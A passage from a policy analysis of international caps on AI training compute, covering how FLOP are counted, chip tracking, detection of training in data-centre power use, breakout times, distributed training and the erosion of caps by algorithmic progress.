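A ceiling also needs rules about which computations count toward a model's total. Miotti's draft refers to the compute "required to develop" a system and gives little more detail. As a general principle, Aguirre proposes counting every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through its training and data to the point where a human made a significant change. According to Aguirre, the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include less computation.

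Reinforcement learning is the easiest case, and both Aguirre and the MIRI draft count it toward the ceiling. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Test conditions varied, but the pattern is clear enough that a ceiling on pretraining alone would miss much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan warns that such a ceiling could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

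Aguirre and MIRI differ on whether discarded runs count toward the ceiling. Aguirre leaves out trial models that people train and then discard. This exemption depends on people choosing which trials to keep, so more discarded runs would count as AI systems take over that choice. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best settings if these adjust a model's parameters.

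Developers also train new models on text written by older ones. Aguirre would add the compute used to write that text and to train the older model to the new model's total. The same rule applies to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and to fine-tuning, where the new model's total includes the original model's entire total. The MIRI definition covers only processes that adjust a model's parameters, so compute used to write training data appears not to count.

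A cap must also define its unit of computation, because chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits and are faster with fewer. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training at 16 bits or fewer, and the draft has no rule for converting between the two. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that changing the number format cannot reduce the total.

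Suppose a developer trains a network with 30 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and abandoned trial runs used another 3 × 10^23. An older model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of the tokens, which took 8 × 10^23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Training that older model on 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

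| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Under a ceiling of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^23 | Legal |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8.1 × 10^23 | Legal |
| The same, plus abandoned trials | 1.1 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| The same without the trials, plus writing the generated text | 1.6 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| The same, plus training the older model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Illegal |

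Aguirre's rules give the lowest figure. The model would be legal under Aguirre's ceiling, and the developer would only have to register it. The MIRI definitions seem to give 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if inspectors count the abandoned trials as part of the run.

A low ceiling is therefore hard to combine with broad accounting. If a small model's total includes the compute used to train every large model it learned from, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would outlaw many small models, perhaps including some whose developers didn't know their web data contained AI-written text. If none of that compute counts, the owners of the largest old models can use them to train new ones that stay just below the limit. The MIRI draft is meant to close this gap by restricting training above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list, with data generation counted as a method.

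### What a low ceiling would cost

MIRI concedes that a ceiling set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues also expect losses for industry and financial markets, and an end to the American lead. Aguirre, who proposes a much higher ceiling, accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real cost.

A cap would restrict general models most and specialized systems least. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, by Aguirre's figure. That is around 10^20 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring. MIRI would cap new models at 10^24 FLOP, and it estimates that a training run of that size costs about a million dollars.

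Lower thresholds also expose more secrets. At MIRI's price for compute, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. Anyone planning one would have to submit the training code, open all the training data to inspection and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could not take data away, but they would remember what they had read. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same three levels but kept information about declared runs inside an international agency unless the agency found a violation. The later draft shares that information with both governments, because neither would trust an agency's word. Aguirre's registration requirement begins at 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times higher, and would affect far fewer developers.

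Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to concentrate chips, monitor training runs and track researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because a successful private project might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He still favors legal limits on speed to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

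The argument about authoritarian states is strongest against a halt by democracies alone. The MIRI draft would bind China as well, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. Amodei also has a commercial interest in where the ceiling is set, since a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent Anthropic from training successors to its current models at near their present scale. But the disagreement about safety would exist without that interest. If careful developers can make advanced AI safe within a few years, a low ceiling gives up medicines and economic growth for little in return. Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades, in which case developers could not safely deliver many of those benefits on the faster schedule.

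## Enforcement through chips and data centers

Developers and governments that think a cap gives up too much have a reason to break it. To make cheating unattractive, others may have to stop 90% or even 99% of attempts. Advocates of a cap think this is achievable because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, hard to make and easy to notice when they run together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: tracking new chips into monitored sites, finding the chips that people already own, and making sure that nobody uses a monitored site for a forbidden run.

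### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made with one generation of TSMC's technology, which probably only two or three plants can run.

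Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data center. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Otherwise, a government might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and leave. A factory can supply a country for much longer than the few years a chip is useful. The two countries could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

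Taiwan complicates this plan, because China claims the island and would probably object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a way around the problem. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China's smaller but growing chip industry would need inspectors too.

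Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part of enforcement feasible today, since governments could, as a last resort, halt production at a handful of plants. Secret factories are not yet a serious worry because they would be too large and complex to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, likewise finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. But tracking new chips leaves the old ones unaccounted for, and a developer evading the cap needs only enough chips for one training run, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

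### Finding the chips that already exist

Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, although it searched only for large facilities and only in public sources.

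Governments could learn much more by requiring owners to report their chips, comparing the reports with manufacturers' sales records, questioning the technicians who build data centers, and paying people to hand chips over. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Inspectors would reach those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. The draft agreement itself gives governments only 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 and move it into a declared site. The slower timetable looks more realistic, though it gives owners more time to hide chips.

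The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold, while a much higher one would let people complete large training runs without supervision. The rule also covers clusters with more memory than 16 H100s, even if their processors are slower.

Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Electricity records may help find smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty American households, and would use it day and night, unlike most businesses. Utilities have already looked for loads this small. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, because they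 might be growing cannabis. In British Columbia, a utility compared the power entering local lines with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and reduced cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that those growers used 20 to 40 kilowatts per site.

Even so, a small cluster will not always stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks. If dangerous training needs less compute, inspectors must look for smaller sites, which resemble ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

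### Monitoring declared data centers

Most large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners, with inspectors and instruments added. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

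People could keep running existing models at these sites, so inspectors would need to distinguish inference from training. One clue is how power use changes over time. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference lacks this regular pattern because users' requests arrive at irregular times.

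In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the readings of a power meter outside the operator's control. Their detector tracks the beat in the power readings as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, it recognized at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Concealment made single readings much less reliable, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise tested. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute.

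These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the data came from a model of a data center, not a real one. Other periodic work could also set off a false alarm. Inspectors would therefore combine meters with cameras and visits, and could rerun part of a declared job to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training with current methods needs far more data exchange than inference does. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, Scher and colleagues would require the operator to switch the chips off.

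AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes relying mainly on human inspectors. Americans and Chinese would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and records of computing jobs. This could start sooner than a scheme that needs new equipment. It would also expose trade secrets to a rival, which the commentary accepts, arguing that determined states can steal them anyway. A government that agrees may still not want to give a rival open access. Inspectors in known companies also cannot see a secret project elsewhere, so the plan depends on supplier records to show whether any chips are missing.

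Any of these methods might be subverted, and Barnett notes that the suspicion alone could undermine an agreement between rivals. The rivals would then have to choose between more intrusive inspection and switching the chips off, which would end the income from existing AI services.

### Controls built into the chips

Engineers have proposed functions that would let chips enforce some of the rules themselves.

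A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A fixed set would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with approved partners, so owners could not combine small clusters into a large one. Metered use, also called offline licensing, would give each chip a permit that expires unless the authorities renew it. Attested training would use hardware or software to produce evidence of what a chip had computed, which inspectors could compare with the operator's declaration without reading the model or its data.

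| Function | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power meters and cameras outside the chips | Exist |
| Secure areas inside chips that could support tracking | Exist on modern AI chips, but without tracking software |
| Recognizing training from power use | Prototype, tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Attested training | Early development |
| Location checks built into chips | Proposal |
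| Fixed sets | Proposal |
| Metered use | Proposal |

The last three entries rest on *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which found in May that current hardware had none of these functions. Owners could add them to older chips only if the right basic software was already there. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to build a "pause button" from such functions and a limit on each chip's total operations, but they concede that not all of them are ready to use.

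It is uncertain how long these enforcement measures would take to develop. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for versions that could resist a capable state, and months for weaker ones. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress, so they counted the same estimate from the later date. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, similarly estimates that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built hardware and a data center that both sides had checked. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, urged the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare such measures.

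Even if new chips could enforce a cap perfectly, millions of older ones would stay in use for years. A cap that began in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, meters and records.

### Breakout time

How quickly those inspectors must act depends on the breakout time. If a run takes F FLOP and the party that breaks the cap has N H100-equivalents, each doing about 10^15 useful operations per second, the time in seconds is

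t = F / (N × 10^15)

This speed assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's maximum rate. It is two and a half times the typical speed used earlier, so the estimates are cautious from an inspector's point of view.

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
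| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |

The shortest times in the table are theoretical, because developers could not divide a run of 10^24 FLOP finely enough among a million chips to finish it in 17 minutes. A real project would also need time for preparation and failed attempts. But the table shows that inspectors would have months to find a 16-chip cluster and much less time to catch a prohibited run in a large data center.

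The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. In that time, about 23,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in three hours, while the power meter needs a full day of readings to detect a skillfully disguised run. Nuclear inspections offer little guidance for catching runs this short. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Inspectors would have to be at the largest data centers all the time, and someone on site would need the authority to cut the power without first consulting two governments.

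A small breach of a low ceiling is harder to catch, but a low ceiling gives more warning before a violator can build superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP, which a party with a million chips would need 12 days to perform. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the run would become illegal within the first 17 minutes, leaving almost the whole 12 days for a response. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, the run would remain legal until it was nearly complete, unless inspectors had found out how large it was going to be.

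Twelve days is still very little time if a government openly expels the inspectors. Cameras and meters would reveal the breach, but other states would have to decide at once whether to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force. A limit on annual chip production is partly meant to give them more time, since halving the number of chips, N, doubles the breakout time. Governments could also destroy the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose today's AI services and because they are optimistic that monitoring would work. Someone less confident in monitoring could reasonably choose destruction.

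### Smuggled chips and military sites

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, despite American export controls. If the chips were gathered in one place, 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in four months, and 1 million could do it in 12 days. Presumably many of them are scattered or already in use in ordinary data centers. But with a tenfold range in the estimate, the United States could not tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. If China declared 500,000 smuggled chips, that might be all of them or only half.

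Governments could send undercover buyers into the smuggling trade, watch the repair shops that smuggled chips pass through, and pay informants. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman explains that the bill is modeled on a program that pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Rewards work best against companies, whose employees can report them to a government that will act, and are much weaker against a state that runs a secret project itself.

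Military data centers raise a similar difficulty, because armies don't want foreign inspectors near their computers. The MIRI draft would allow lighter and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but leaves the details to the parties. Barnett expects some governments to refuse even these checks, and thinks others might stockpile chips before a cap began. An honest government would also have trouble convincing its rivals that its bases contained no hidden clusters.

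An outright exemption for military sites would defeat the cap, because one exempt cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in four months. Electricity meters at the perimeter might be the most acceptable compromise, since they record a site's power use and none of its data. But they would work only at sites a government had declared.

### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that a rival would reach the point where the leaders stopped in about six months if only the United States halted, and in a couple of years if only the United States and China did. How much longer the rival would need to reach superintelligence is unknown. But a couple of years is far less than the decades the researchers think safety work could take, so by their estimates a US-China agreement would fail unless the two countries could also restrain everyone else.

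The members' main tool would be control over the supply of chips. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and the members might also stop them from renting chips abroad. These states would fall behind as their old chips wore out. Members would have access to chips, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join.

Chips that these states already own would remain a problem for several years. A country with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Satellites would probably show the data center, and members would then have to choose a response, ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to an attack on the site. Barnett thinks that pressure or the threat of force could manage a few such states, but that a large stock of untracked chips among them could make the scheme unworkable. That becomes more likely the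 longer chips spread before a cap begins.

### Training spread over many small clusters

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents assumes that people cannot usefully combine small clusters in different places. Until recently this was a fair assumption, because chips exchange data so often during training that developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of a model and only occasionally combine its results with those of other sites over the internet.

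The largest published run using the best-known family of these methods produced Covenant-72B and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's ceiling and far below the frontier. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, modeled how much larger such runs could get if no site crossed the registration limit. Rahman estimated that a run of 10^24 FLOP would need less than $2 million of hardware, 10^25 about $31 million and 10^26 about $3.8 billion. Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, so the 10^26 run would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

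The figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments. Rahman considers the general finding robust but warns of substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. Parshall uses a modified version of the same model, assumes faster connections, and estimates that a run of that size would need a much smaller operation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It cites Mueller's broader objection that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governments could control it only by controlling all computing infrastructure. This overstates the present situation, since distributed training still needs specialized chips from a few factories. But it may become true if the trend continues unrestrained, and Scher and colleagues would ban research into such training methods for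 this reason.

Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic or limiting its speed would help much. Better options are a chip register, rewards for informants, short-notice inspections and the memory limit for unregistered clusters, which would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. A project spread across many places also needs people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them might report it.

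Inspectors could also visit sites at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States where a 16-chip cluster might escape notice in electricity records. If inspectors visit a fraction f of them and a secret run uses k, the chance that they miss every one is

(1 − f)^k

Parshall estimates that a cheater would need 131 sites to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP over two years. Inspectors who visited 2.3% of the candidate sites would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 131.

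| Size of the secret run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Under less favorable assumptions about where clusters could be, the middle figure rises to 6,748, or 9,780 for a 99% chance of success. All of these figures depend on inspectors recognizing every cluster they visit.

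Random inspection works badly against a run just above MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because such a run would need only one or two sites. For two sites, the same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year. Inspectors would therefore miss most small breaches but probably catch a run a hundred times the ceiling. That is good enough as long as superintelligence needs at least 10^26 FLOP. If that requirement fell to 10^25, inspectors in the United States alone would have to make tens of thousands of visits a year.

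Parshall's estimates also assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data, which might be true when a government polices its own companies. A government hiding its own clusters could falsify the data and refuse entry to foreign inspectors. Rahman rates a chip register and short-notice inspections as only moderately effective against states, and informants as weak. The main protection against a determined government is that it could not easily obtain chips that nobody else had counted.

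## How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

A fixed cap limits the size of training runs, but the compute needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling as methods and data improve. A limit that puts superintelligence out of reach in the cap's first year may therefore permit it some years later, even if everyone obeys the law.

### Effective compute and the life of a cap

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

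effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors can count. Algorithmic efficiency measures how far methods have reduced the operations needed to train an equally good model since a base year. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's did, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP by last year's standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a 2022 estimate that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, which multiplies it by about 2.5 each year.

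Let D be the compute that a dangerous system would need with today's methods, C the cap, and g the factor by which efficiency grows each year. After t years, the largest legal run has an effective compute of C × g^t. The cap stops working when this equals D, so it holds for

t = ln(D / C) / ln(g)

| D / C | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
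| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

If superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, algorithms would have to become 1,000 times more efficient before it could be trained under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 would last as long only if superintelligence needed 10^30. Because efficiency grows exponentially, lowering the ceiling adds little time. A ceiling ten times lower would last 2.1 years longer if efficiency triples each year, and about seven months longer if it grows sixtyfold each year.

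These lifetimes are short enough that much of the incentive to race would remain. At the 5% discount rate assumed earlier, a company would value a prize 6.3 years away at 74% of its value today. Competitors could also win in a new way, by being the first to find a method efficient enough to build the forbidden system with a permitted amount of compute. Rivals would have more trouble noticing such a discovery than noticing a data center.

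Enforcement gets harder at the same rate. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a system that takes four months to train today would take about four days on the same chips three years from now. At that rate, the compute needed for a secret run spread over small clusters would fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP in about four years, and by Parshall's estimates, inspectors would then have to make about ninety times as many visits to catch one.

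Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose such a card performs 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A training requirement of 10^27 FLOP would fall to that yearly total in about eleven and a half years at g = 3, and in about three years at g = 60.

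### How researchers measure the gains

To estimate g, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past language models, which let them separate the effect of later methods from the effect of larger runs. They found that the required compute halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year, or 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The higher figures come from more recent work by Scher and by Ho.

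The range is so wide partly because researchers use different measures of performance. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. An estimate based on the index would therefore show far more progress between them than one based on loss. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

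Estimates also differ in how they treat data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from several years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a margin of 1,000 would last almost eleven years. But the experiments used only public methods, very small runs and fairly easy tests.

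Companies may get higher figures for algorithmic efficiency gains because their training runs keep growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, efficiency seems to have risen about threefold. But if the company had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure is the one that applies under a cap. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains rest on the first calculation, but thinks the correction is probably small when companies compare models only a year apart.

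The historical data may also be biased, since the most efficient methods and the largest runs tended to arrive together. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten. Spread over a decade, that reduction would lower the yearly rate only from about 2.8 to 2.2.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large runs far more than small ones, which poses a more serious challenge to the usual estimates. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, training versions with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend holds up to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a notable model in 2023, the Transformer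 would need 352 times less compute. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between network size and data, adds another factor of 3.7.

Together these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts equally. At about 10^15 FLOP, by contrast, all the innovations from 2012 to 2023 produced less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for better data. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

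How much this helps a cap depends on where governments set it. A gain of just under 100-fold over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. The reconstructed gain at 10^22 FLOP is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold margin would last a little over nine years. MIRI's ceiling is nearly 80 times higher still, so developers under it could have gained a lot from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Such a ceiling slows erosion only if the next important methods help only in runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. The finding is more reassuring about secret runs on a handful of chips.

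The result also depends on extrapolating a long way from tiny models, so small errors in the trend would greatly change the final multiples. It leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in how quickly loss falls with scale and judged that such changes contributed negligibly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. An extreme version of scale dependence is

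capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until compute grows, so a cap would stop progress altogether. But researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their employers were buying more chips every year. If a cap made large runs illegal, many of them would presumably look for methods that work in small ones. Patel and Han suggest one place to look, since careful filtering of data probably helps small models more than large ones.

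### How much compute the research itself needs

A cap might also slow its own erosion by depriving researchers of the chips they need to test ideas. Barnett, who works at MIRI, investigated this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), before writing *The Closing Window*. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, in the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and in the models those two models were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

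Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer in 2017 used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 25,000th of MIRI's ceiling, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. They include faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model, though the checks may require many chips. ZeRO, one of the nine, is a technique for dividing training among chips. Its developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, but hardly any operations in total.

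Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half needed no more compute per project than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (on the order of 10^21 FLOP), and about half would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. Both limits are much stricter than a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on single training runs, since a research project can consist of many small runs. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

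That may change, because research is becoming more expensive. Among projects that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so falling prices explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median project will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A project of that size could not run on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, so inspectors would have a chance to see it.

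Several gaps in the data could make caps look weaker than they would be. Research papers rarely report failed experiments, and proving that an idea works at scale often takes later, larger experiments. The data also omit post-training methods and work that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep secret. But past spending could make caps look stronger than they would be, because it does not show how much compute researchers needed. If they were short of chips, they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that take less compute to develop.

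Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, although some matter far more than others. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of all progress on the logarithmic scale. Either of Barnett's caps would have allowed the original Transformer experiments. A single discovery like that could outweigh everything the caps prevented. However, Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a cap might keep researchers from recognizing it.

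### The loss records of 2026

Outsiders know little about leading companies' current methods, but OpenAI's chief scientist published some evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, to less than 0.8 for current models and to about 0.76 for a newer one.

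*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fits one straight line to pretraining loss in the years before February 2026 and another to the months after it. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 on the second, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

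This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast. With efficiency included, the scaling law becomes

L = E + A / (aC)^α

where C is now the compute of a training run and a is algorithmic efficiency. Loss depends only on their product, so a company that quadruples its compute gets the same improvement as one that quadruples its efficiency. OpenAI plotted its losses by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is what anyone would need to separate the two.

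Even the growth of effective compute is uncertain, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. Suppose the scaling exponent, α, is 0.15 and loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Effective compute has doubled if the minimum loss, E, is 0.40, but it has grown by a factor of 4.4 if E is 0.60.

The sudden change may have a less dramatic explanation. In gw's Shortform (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, part of the acceleration was catching up and will not continue.

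Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that the change is less clear, perhaps because the loss had kept falling before then. General indexes of capability show no similar change. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise test scores without lowering loss. The records therefore give no usable value for g, though they are evidence against pretraining stalling by itself.

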